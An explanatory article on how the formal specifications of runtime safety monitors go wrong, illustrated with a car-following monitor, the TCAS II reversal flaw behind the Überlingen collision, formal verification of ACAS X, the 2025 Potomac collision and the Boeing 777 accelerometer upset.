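# Errors in the Formal Safety Specifications of Runtime Monitors

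## What does a runtime monitor check, and how can its specification be wrong?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks another system's behaviour against a stated rule while that system runs. When the system breaks the rule, or is about to, the monitor raises an alarm or acts to prevent harm. Engineers use monitors in aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, robots and ordinary software. Runtime verification, the research field that studies monitors, grew out of a workshop that began in 2001, according to Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, though people in other fields had worked on monitoring long before.

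The rule, together with the conditions under which it should hold, is the monitor's specification. An accident can happen even when a monitor meets its specification exactly, because the people who wrote the specification may have overlooked a danger or assumed something false about the world. Testing the monitor against the specification will not expose such a mistake, since the monitor does what the specification requires. Some specifications are formal, meaning they are written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Few of the systems in the accident record had a formal specification, and the engineers who built them mostly worked from requirements in ordinary prose, which are open to nearly all the same mistakes.

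### Traces, rules and verdicts

A monitor checks a trace, which lists the events of a single run of the system in order. An event can be anything the equipment reports, such as a button press, a sensor reading, or a message. Choosing which events to include is part of writing the specification. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light with the rule that red should follow green. If the trace also includes pedestrians' button presses, then "green, button, red" can break the rule as written, even though the light behaved properly.

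A simple vehicle monitor will serve as the example from here on. Suppose a car has a forward radar that measures the distance d to the vehicle ahead ten times a second, so that its trace is a list such as 31.0, 30.4, 29.9 metres. The rule is that this distance must always be at least some minimum, d_min, which we can set at 10 metres. In temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, the rule is

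□ (d ≥ d_min)

where the box means "always". The most common such language, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a trace as a sequence of steps and has three other basic operators: ◇ for "eventually", ○ for "at the next step" and U for "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) treats measured quantities as functions of continuous time, which suits a distance or a speed. It has no "next", because continuous time has no next instant.

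LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. The usual solution, which Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) set out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, is to consider every possible continuation of the record so far. If all of them would break the rule, the record is a "bad prefix" and the verdict is false. If all of them would satisfy the rule, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is inconclusive. For the car, any record containing a reading of 9.8 metres is a bad prefix, since no later reading can undo the violation. The verdict can never be true, because the car could still get too close later, so this monitor can only return false or inconclusive.

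A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it contains a bad prefix, a finite record that is enough to show the violation. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is instead a liveness property, which no finite record can refute. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), the computer scientist John Rushby points out that monitoring can guarantee only safety properties, but that adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A monitor could check that the pumps run at least once an hour, but not that fuel is eventually pumped. The rules in this case were ordinary software requirements, and Rushby traces the failure to them.

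Software can then build the monitor from the formula. For an LTL formula, the monitor is a finite-state machine that reads one event at a time and moves between states, each of which has a verdict. The machine for the car has two states. It starts in "inconclusive" and stays there while d is at least d_min. The first lower reading moves it to "false", where it remains. Other tools build monitors from specifications in other languages. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes RTLola, in which an engineer translates an English rule into equations over streams of sensor data and a compiler turns these into a program or a hardware circuit.

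### Monitors that intervene

The monitor described so far only reports problems, which is often too late for a physical system. Abate and colleagues observe that by the time the monitor detects a coming violation, the system may be unable to avoid it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

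In runtime assurance, a monitor can override the system it watches. The classic example is the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller that nobody has been able to verify normally runs the system. The architecture also includes a simple backup controller that engineers can show is safe, such as one that only brakes. A monitor watches the system's state, and switching logic hands control to the backup when the system nears the edge of the region in which the backup can still keep it safe.

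For the car, some school physics gives the edge of that region. Suppose the vehicle ahead has stopped. A car at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can still respect the rule as long as

d − d_min ≥ v²/(2a).

At every step the switching logic computes where the car would be after carrying out the main controller's next command. If that state satisfies the inequality, the command goes through. If it does not, the backup brakes. Full braking from any state inside the region keeps the car inside it, so a car that starts there never leaves. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the backup must take over when the stopped vehicle is 35 metres away. (A moving vehicle ahead calls for a more elaborate formula.)

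Arrangements like this work in practice. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

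Runtime assurance appeals to designers of autonomous vehicles because they need not verify the neural network that drives. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an active aviation standard, offers it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add a Simplex layer to vehicles that use large AI models, and let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its use hold. Their design can also "shield" the controller by blocking or altering a single dangerous command without replacing the controller. Either way, engineers must instead verify the monitor, the backup and the specification. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists some of what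 they must still show: that a failure in shared sensors or power supplies cannot disable both controllers, that the switching logic detects hazards early enough, and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

### What a proof establishes

Rushby writes the general form of a safety proof as

A1, …, An, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ stands for "proves". S is the design, R is the requirement, and A1 to An are the assumptions. The line means that the design meets the requirement under these assumptions. For the car, S is the switching logic with its backup, and R is □ (d ≥ d_min). The assumptions include a road that allows braking of 8 metres per second squared, a radar that measures the gap correctly, and brakes that respond at once.

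If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the backup still takes over at 35 metres, as designed, but the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 16 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it covers only roads with good grip. It also doesn't help if R is the wrong requirement, because the proof then shows only that the car will reliably meet that wrong requirement.

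The software engineer Michael Jackson used an earlier version of the same formula, E, S ⊢ R, in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), with E for facts about the environment. Jackson argued that these facts are needed because people's requirements are about the world, such as a lift stopping level with the floor, but a computer interacts with the world only through a few sensors and switches. In his example, a sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The software therefore cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car starts coasting 12 inches, the same correct software will stop it too high, and passengers will have to step down.

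This is the difference between verification and validation. Hobbs and colleagues describe verification as answering "Did we build the system right?" and validation as answering "Did we build the right system?" They use a separate term, model validation, for checking how well a model represents reality. A proof is part of verification. Further proof from the same premises cannot show whether A1 to An are true or whether R is what people need, because those are questions about the world.

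### Five kinds of specification error

Jackson attributed requirements failures to three causes: engineers did not identify the true requirement, expressed it badly, or reasoned wrongly about the environment. Monitors can fail in two more ways, because a monitor has to sense a violation and a person or system has to respond to it.

**A specification can omit a hazard.** The rule □ (d ≥ d_min) covers only the distance to the vehicle ahead. A cyclist coming out of a side street does not change d, and neither does a lorry closing from behind, so the car can hit the cyclist or be hit by the lorry without violating the rule. Better radar or a stronger proof would not fix this, because someone has to think of the hazard when writing the specification.

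A specification can rest on **a false assumption about the world, the sensors or people**. The icy road is an example of a false assumption about the world. An assumption about the sensors is false if a radar has slipped out of alignment and reads three metres too long. An assumption about people is false if the monitor only sounds an alarm and its designers counted on the driver to brake within a second, but the driver takes three. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, and proposes monitoring the assumptions too. That expectation is based on experience with incidents rather than a count of them, but it fits what certification does well. Developers of flight software test their code very thoroughly against its requirements, so the errors that remain are more likely to be in the requirements and their assumptions.

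**A formula that does not mean what its writer meant.** The radar sometimes has nothing in front of it, so an engineer decides to apply the rule only when there is a vehicle ahead, and writes

□ ahead → (d ≥ d_min)

The formula is wrong, though it looks right, because by the usual convention the box applies only to the word next to it. The formula therefore means "if there is a vehicle ahead at every moment of the run, then the distance is sufficient at the first moment". Any record, however unsafe, could continue with a stretch of empty road, which would make the formula true. The formula therefore has no bad prefixes, and a correctly built monitor for it can never raise an alarm. The engineer needed one more pair of brackets: □ (ahead → d ≥ d_min). Researchers make mistakes of this kind too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by its own account the first study of how people misunderstand LTL,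 surveyed both learners and researchers and found several misconceptions.

Sometimes the specification's writer knows that the formula doesn't fully capture the requirement and accepts this. Schwenger gives the example of a rule that a barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second. RTLola counts the readings once a second, because checking every possible one-second window could need unlimited memory. If three readings arrive in the first half of one second and seven in the second half, then seven and three in the halves of the next second, both counts are ten. The monitor therefore misses the violation in the one-second window between the two midpoints, when 14 readings arrived. A distance monitor that samples too slowly would similarly miss a brief dip below d_min.

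**A correct detection followed by a harmful response.** Another car cuts in on the motorway, the gap drops to 8 metres, and the monitor correctly reports a violation. The backup brakes with full force, and the lorry behind hits the monitored car. The rule was sensible, but nobody had specified when the backup should not brake with full force.

Because of this danger, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements, which they wrote in ordinary English, in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". For example, the system must not pull up during aerial refuelling. Unnecessary interventions could also leave pilots without protection, since one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

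A response can be more dangerous than the supposed fault. Rushby cites the case of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were fighting to recover from a violent upset on 12 May 1997. A hard-coded check in the display system, not based on formal logic, treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the screens in the middle of the recovery. The detection was also wrong, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

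A specification can depend on a condition that the available sensors cannot observe. For example, a car may be following a flatbed lorry with steel pipes that stick out three metres behind it. The radar beam passes under the pipes and returns from the back of the lorry, so the radar reads 12 metres when the real gap is 9. The trace is the same with or without the pipes. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes the problem abstractly. A system emits the signal p at every step, and in some runs an error occurs at one of those steps without changing anything that the observer can see. No monitor can tell these runs from healthy ones, because they look identical for ever. If the error always led to a visible signal later, a monitor could infer it after the fact, though perhaps too late to be of use.

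In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no program can meet it without different equipment, because ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another. Zheng and colleagues likewise explain that a monitor for a learning-based vehicle may be unable to check a property on the road even if engineers can verify it at design time, because the property depends on hidden physical states or on the future.

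One accident can fall into several of these categories. The steel pipes case could equally count as a false assumption, since the designers assumed the radar reading was the true gap. It needs a different repair from the crooked radar, because a mechanic can realign a crooked radar, but even a perfect radar of the same type will miss the pipes.

### Errors in the monitor's own code

In all five cases the monitor's program may be flawless. With a coding error, the specification is right but the program departs from it, for instance because a programmer compared a distance in feet with a limit in metres. Testing and proof are well suited to finding these errors because the program can be compared with a correct specification.

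Errors in the monitor's code still matter. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components whose correctness the safety of the rest depends on, and Bartocci and colleagues give this as a reason to generate monitors automatically instead of writing them by hand. Proof that the generated code is correct remains uncommon. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and describes most deployed runtime-verification tools as unverified. But a fully verified generator still takes the formula as given. If the engineer leaves out the brackets, it will produce a monitor that implements the faulty formula correctly and never sounds an alarm.

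## Why did the airliner collision-avoidance logic miss some collisions?

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, is a runtime monitor that large airliners must carry. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one is about to come too close. Engineers wrote its requirements in a formal language, which is true of few systems in the accident record. Even so, two airliners nearly collided over Japan in 2001, and two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002. In both cases TCAS II followed its rules, but those rules did not properly handle what the pilots did.

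The US National Transportation Safety Board had been asking for a collision-avoidance system since 1969. In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided near Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and in 1989 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made one such system, TCAS, compulsory for large airliners. A research group at Irvine that included the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote the requirements in RSML, a language that describes a system as nested state machines. According to *TCAS specification*, a page of University of Washington course notes, the FAA adopted the RSML text, which was about 400 pages long, as the official version.

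Those notes concern version 6.00, from 1993. The rules that failed arrived with version 7.0, and the engineers who later corrected them worked in pseudocode, a structured notation somewhere between English and program code. (Researchers have also searched the RSML text by machine for gaps and contradictions, but such a search cannot show how pilots behave.)

### How TCAS II picks a direction

TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and gets their distance, altitude and rough bearing from the replies. If another aircraft is closing in, the pilots first hear a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", which prompts them to look for it. If the threat grows, they hear a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". Resolution advisories never involve a turn. Pilots learn to obey a resolution advisory immediately but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone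 (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). In runtime assurance terms, the fallback is a pilot carrying out the resolution advisory.

The logic chooses a direction by projecting the aircraft's path forward and selecting a manoeuvre that should increase the separation. It uses a standard model of the pilot, also used in safety studies, which assumes that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches the advised rate of climb or descent. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

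The first choice of advisories can turn out badly, for instance because one crew does the opposite of what its advisory requires. The logic can then reverse the advisories, so a crew that was descending hears "Climb, climb NOW". Version 6.04a allowed reversals only against aircraft without TCAS. Version 7.0, from 2000, also allowed them between two equipped aircraft.

*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, describes the conditions for reversing an advisory. The logic keeps its original direction as long as the projection shows that direction resolving the conflict. The projection assumes that the aircraft's own crew is following the advisory, but makes no such assumption about the other crew. With a few exceptions, the logic permits only one reversal per encounter, and version 7.0 also required a minimum vertical distance between the aircraft before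 it would reverse.

### Two aircraft going down together

Suppose two airliners, A and B, converge at the same altitude. A controller tells A's crew to descend. At the same moment, TCAS II issues a "climb" instruction to A and a "descend" instruction to B. A's crew follows the controller, B's crew follows TCAS, and both aircraft descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

A's unit does not reverse its advisory because, with 25 seconds to go, it projects A's path as though the crew were about to comply. In that projection, A stops descending after a five-second delay, starts to climb, and is about 220 feet above its present height at the closest point. B, which really is descending, will by then be 625 feet below A's present height. The unit therefore projects a separation of about 845 feet and keeps its advisory, although the real separation will be zero.

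B's unit is better placed to reverse its advisory because it does not depend on A's crew manoeuvring compatibly, but the other condition prevents it. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that version 7.0 will not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft remain within 100 feet of each other vertically. Two aircraft that start at the same height and descend at the same rate never get 100 feet apart.

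EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributory factor in two accidents. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan, and people were hurt. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from air traffic control and TCAS and did not follow the TCAS advisory to climb. Both aircraft descended in what FlightGlobal calls a "vertical chase". Zeitlin and colleagues judge that a reversal might have prevented the harm in each case.

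European analysts already knew of the weakness, later called SA01. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports that modelling studies had exposed it in early 2000, before either accident. This supports using modelling to find specification errors, though this one was not corrected in time. By 2006 investigators knew of twelve SA01 incidents: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. They had found such incidents wherever anyone had set up a programme to look for them.

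The assumption that crews obey advisories was a significant simplification. Since 1994 a radar sensor at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has recorded advisories and aircraft movements within about 60 nautical miles of Boston. Zeitlin and colleagues report that most pilots in these data failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. This may happen for ordinary reasons, such as a conflicting instruction from the controller, the pilot's belief that the other aircraft is in sight, a high workload, or a display that is easy to misread. This specification error is a false assumption about people, and evidence against it was accumulating several years before version 7.0 came into use.

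### One collision every four years

How much did the flaw matter? European analysts started from a single large airline, which had two SA01 events between equipped aircraft from April 2001 to May 2002. It flew 30,190 hours a month, or about 423,000 hours over the fourteen months, which gives

2 / 423,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ events per flight hour.

From the geometry of the known incidents, they put the chance that such an event ends in a collision at 4.6 × 10⁻³, or roughly one in 220. Multiplying the two gives

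4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour.

Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in European airspace, so the result is 0.27 collisions a year, or about one every four years. That exceeded the rate regulators accept for a catastrophic failure.

The estimate is rough because its first factor is based on two events. Zeitlin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for that factor of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the collision probability is right, the low end means about one collision in thirty years and the high end about one a year. A later European analysis, reported by FlightGlobal, estimated one every three years, which it put at more than 25 times the tolerable rate. Even one airliner collision in thirty years would be a poor result for a fault that engineers know how to reduce, so the exact figure hardly affects the decision.

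### Teaching the logic that pilots may disobey

The correction, CP112E, has a part for each of the two faults. The unit now monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed after issuing an advisory. If the aircraft is not moving as advised, the logic drops the assumption of compliance and projects the path from the measured vertical speed. In the example, A's projection would now show a collision, and the logic would probably choose "descend" for A, which A is already doing. B's crew would then hear "Climb, climb NOW".

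CP112E also relaxes the requirement for vertical separation to allow a reversal when the aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other. This helps when only one aircraft has TCAS and the other, following a controller's instructions, happens to descend with it.

Engineers who reviewed the pseudocode for the proposed correction by hand, separately from the simulations, found that it also contained what Zeitlin and colleagues describe as a few significant logical errors.

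Several teams then tested the change on millions of simulated encounters. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near-collision with TCAS) / P(near-collision without TCAS)

The table gives results from Zeitlin and colleagues for pairs of TCAS-equipped aircraft in which one crew ignored its advisories. A ratio of 10% means TCAS removes 90% of the risk. When both crews obeyed, CP112E made almost no difference.

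| Team and encounter model | Version 7.0 | With CP112E |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, US airspace | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, European airspace | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, international standard model | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team, European airspace | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team, international standard model | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| European team, encounters prone to SA01 | 15.9% | 7.2% |

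The change helps in every row. The size of the benefit is less dependable, since two teams using the same international model got figures for version 7.0 that differed by a factor of almost four. The benefit also depends on the logic having time to detect that a crew is disobeying an advisory. In encounters prone to SA01, Lincoln Laboratory found that CP112E cut near-collisions by about half at most altitudes but by only 24% in the lowest band, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach. When crews responded slowly, the overall reduction was about 10%.

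CP112E is slightly riskier than version 7.0 when crews follow nearly every advisory. Lincoln Laboratory compared the near-collisions that CP112E would prevent with those it would cause. If every crew obeyed every advisory, the risk from upgrading would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, against 10⁻¹³ from keeping version 7.0, plausibly because a rule for detecting disobedience sometimes misfires on a crew that is complying. The two risks are equal when crews follow about 99% of advisories. The Boston recordings show that actual crews complied less often than that, and below 99% the risk of keeping version 7.0 soon rises to around seven times the risk of upgrading.

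Version 7.1 combined CP112E with another repair, which replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old advisory always meant that the crew should climb or descend less steeply, but the wording did not make that explicit, and EUROCONTROL reports numerous cases in which pilots did the opposite. Espindle and colleagues simulated both changes together on 500,000 encounters drawn from recent US traffic and found version 7.1 safer than version 7.0 at every level of compliance, so the small penalty above 99% compliance disappeared. The gain on this traffic was modest. When one crew ignored its advisories, the risk ratio fell from 9.85% to 9.61%.

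Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015, almost sixteen years after modelling revealed the flaw.

### ACAS X and the search for unsafe advice

The FAA's planned successor, ACAS X, chooses advisories from a huge table of scores rather than from hand-written rules for when to climb. To produce the table, its designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots move, attached a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each disturbance of the pilots, and had a computer work out which advisory scores best in each situation. In flight, the system consults the table and estimates values between the listed points. The specification is now partly in the penalties and the motion model, and no engineer can review the resulting behaviour by reading the table.

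Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the ACAS X developers and found a way to check the table against a proof. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they point out that no system can rule out every near-collision, because two aircraft may already be too close when the encounter begins. They therefore asked in which situations a given advisory is certain to work.

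Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who obeys may climb faster than this, so the worst case for an intruder below is the lowest path that still counts as obeying. Call its height at time t H(t), measured relative to an intruder that keeps a steady vertical speed. It follows a curve while the aircraft accelerates at g/4 and a straight line after that. If the intruder starts at horizontal distance r and relative height h, and closes at speed c, the advisory is safe when, at every future time t,

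|r − c·t| > 500 feet or h < H(t) − 100 feet.

Whenever the two aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below the lowest permitted path. An advisory's safe region is the set of situations that meet this condition. The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that advisories that always stay within their safe regions never lead to a near-collision in the model. They also proved that the condition is equivalent to a set of plain inequalities, which a computer can evaluate quickly.

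They could then check the table point by point. It had 648,591,384,375 points, each a combination of distance, relative height, speeds, angle and previous advisory. The team counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory lay outside its safe region while some other advisory would have been provably safe. Counterexamples made up 2.3% of points if pilots responded after three seconds and 2.4% if they responded at once, more than 15 billion points in each case. The other 97.7% or so is not a measure of safety, because it includes situations in which no advisory was provably safe.

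In one counterexample, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap between them is closing at 180 feet per second and will reach zero in about 22 seconds. Without an advisory, they would pass safely. After 12 seconds they would be at the same height but still more than 1,800 feet apart, and when the horizontal gap reached zero, the airliner would be about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

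The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off about 155 feet above the starting height. When the two aircraft pass, the intruder has descended to about 89 feet above that same starting height, so they are roughly 66 feet apart vertically, with almost no horizontal separation.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving the timing component. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) add in a longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, that the ACAS X team had independently found this type of behaviour through simulation.

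### Counterexamples that are false alarms

Not all of the fifteen billion counterexamples would lead to real collisions, because the model simplifies how aircraft and ACAS X behave. It assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder holds its vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely. Real aircraft often level off after a steep climb or descent. ACAS X also updates its advice every second, and its designers deliberately let it begin with a mild advisory and strengthen it later if necessary. The model counts a mild first advisory as unsafe if it is not enough by itself, even when the next advisory would resolve the conflict.

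To separate the serious cases, the team defined a weaker condition called "safeable", which an advisory meets if a later advisory can still prevent a collision. About 15 billion points had failed the original condition, and between 32 million and 899 million failed this one, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. In one of these failures, both aircraft were descending close together and the table advised the airliner to maintain its descent. Even the steepest descent that ACAS X can advise would not have avoided the intruder, but a climb would have.

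The same simplifications can also make an unsafe situation look safe. A point inside a safe region is safe only if the intruder flies straight, so the guarantee can fail if the intruder turns or changes its rate of descent. At Überlingen, the problem was that an aircraft did not move as the logic expected. The analysis also assumed perfect sensors, examined the listed points but not the values between them, and left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft.

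Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In some of their models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it can turn, which changes the horizontal closing speed. A proof then has to show that the airliner has a winning strategy, meaning a way to stay clear whatever the intruder does within its limits.

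These theorems still assume that the intruder's acceleration has a known maximum, that the airliner can outmanoeuvre the intruder, and that the encounter begins in a safe region. The second assumption is needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The theorems prove that an escape exists, but they don't establish whether the ACAS X table would recommend it.

### No advisory below 900 feet

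On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The jet carried TCAS II version 7.0, which still had the reversal flaw, but the flaw played no part in the collision because TCAS never issued an advisory that could be reversed.

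The jet's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. TCAS II withholds resolution advisories when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet above the ground or climbing below 1,100 feet. The jet was coming in to land, and its radio altimeter read 313 feet just before the impact. Wagner, who led the NTSB's group on the aircraft's systems, concluded that TCAS had worked as designed. The helicopter's transponder was sending the helicopter's altitude to TCAS, so the sensors were not at fault.

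The designers set the limits because, with the equipment of the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Unwanted commands to climb disrupt a landing, and switching the advisories off near the ground prevented them. Modern Mode S transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which gives designers another way to avoid the false alerts, but the NTSB's final report notes that the height limits "were never adjusted".

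It also left out a hazard that was unusually severe at this airport. The helicopter's route that night included a stretch with a recommended maximum altitude of 200 feet, over a river that landing aircraft cross. Any recommended altitudes on other US helicopter charts were above 1,000 feet, except on parts of the Los Angeles chart. At most airports, aircraft would seldom have encountered a helicopter below 900 feet, where the rule stops working.

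Newer technology would have helped only in part. When investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier. ACAS Xa still gave no instruction to climb, because it has the same height limits. Its optimised table and years of formal analysis make no difference at heights where its designers switched resolution advisories off. Lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the simulated risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. Giving the helicopter ACAS Xr, a developmental version for rotorcraft, cut the risk by more than half with no change to the jet's TCAS. The NTSB reports that in a separate simulation, a traffic display using ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

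These results come from simulations, and a lower limit has drawbacks that a count of near-collisions doesn't include. At 300 feet an aircraft has little room to descend, and an unnecessary climb means abandoning a landing. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower limits for ACAS Xa are feasible and, if they prove safe, to require the modified system on every aircraft that must now carry TCAS. That would be a large change, because no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in service when the NTSB published its report in 2026, although the system's standards date from 2018.

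According to Ryan's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (2026), by September 2026 the NTSB had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the response on requiring ADS-B In. In November the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* warned that some hazards around the airport remained.

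## How did sensor, landing and flight-protection logic fail in aircraft and spacecraft?

TCAS II monitors other traffic, but much of the checking software on an aircraft or spacecraft monitors the vehicle itself, for example whether a sensor still works, the wheels are on the ground or the wing is close to a stall. The software runs these checks many times a second and acts on the results, often faster than a pilot could. Between 1993 and 2019, such software acted on a wrong result in a Boeing 777, an Airbus A330, an Airbus A320, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and, most probably, a Mars lander. Investigators describe formal requirements only for the A330. For the others, they cite ordinary written requirements or describe the rules in prose.

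### A broken accelerometer comes back into use

The Boeing 777's flight computers get their acceleration data from a box called the air data inertial reference unit, or ADIRU. It contains six accelerometers, so it can lose one and carry on. Its software had to detect a failed accelerometer and leave that instrument's readings out of the calculation. This redundancy let airlines put off repairs. The first failure in a group of components produced only a maintenance message, and after a second the airline still had three days to replace the unit. (The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in 2005 was also flying with known faults that its rules allowed.)

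On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur went out of control for several minutes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the problem to the failure of accelerometer 5 on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one gave a high reading. The software excluded it, and the aircraft's maintenance computer recorded the fault. The air data inertial reference unit restarted whenever the aircraft's power went off and on again, but its start-up routine did not check that record. This did no harm while the other accelerometers worked. At 17:03:11 on the day of the flight, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but also started using accelerometer 5 again.

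The aircraft was climbing steadily through 36,500 feet on autopilot. Within a fraction of a second, the recorded vertical acceleration changed from about +1 g to −2.3 g. The nose rose to almost 18 degrees and the rate of climb reached 10,560 feet per minute. By the time the aircraft levelled out at about 41,500 feet, its airspeed had fallen from 271 knots to 158, and the stall warning was sounding. The displays had shown the crew that they were close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but re-engaging it set off another climb of 2,000 feet. The crew then flew back by hand and landed safely.

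The flight computer made the upset milder by comparing the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a backup unit and using the middle value. Boeing had kept this safeguard even though analysis and testing during development had indicated that the ADIRU could never produce outputs bad enough to need it.

The evidence is consistent with an error in either the specification or the code. Rushby describes the error as a false assumption in the restart logic that at most one accelerometer was faulty, while the ATSB calls it a latent software error. The ATSB also found that the manufacturers had tested the software against its original requirements, which did not cover a failure with high output followed by a restart and a second failure. Even if a programmer made a coding mistake, testing missed it because nobody had specified this case.

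Experience in service had not revealed the problem either. Four other ADIRUs of the same type had each had two accelerometers fail without any reported bad output, because none had failed in the same way. The unit in this aircraft had worked for four years with the fault inside it. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper on the incident, takes its title from this side effect of redundancy, in which a system that tolerates one fault can hide the conditions for a worse one.

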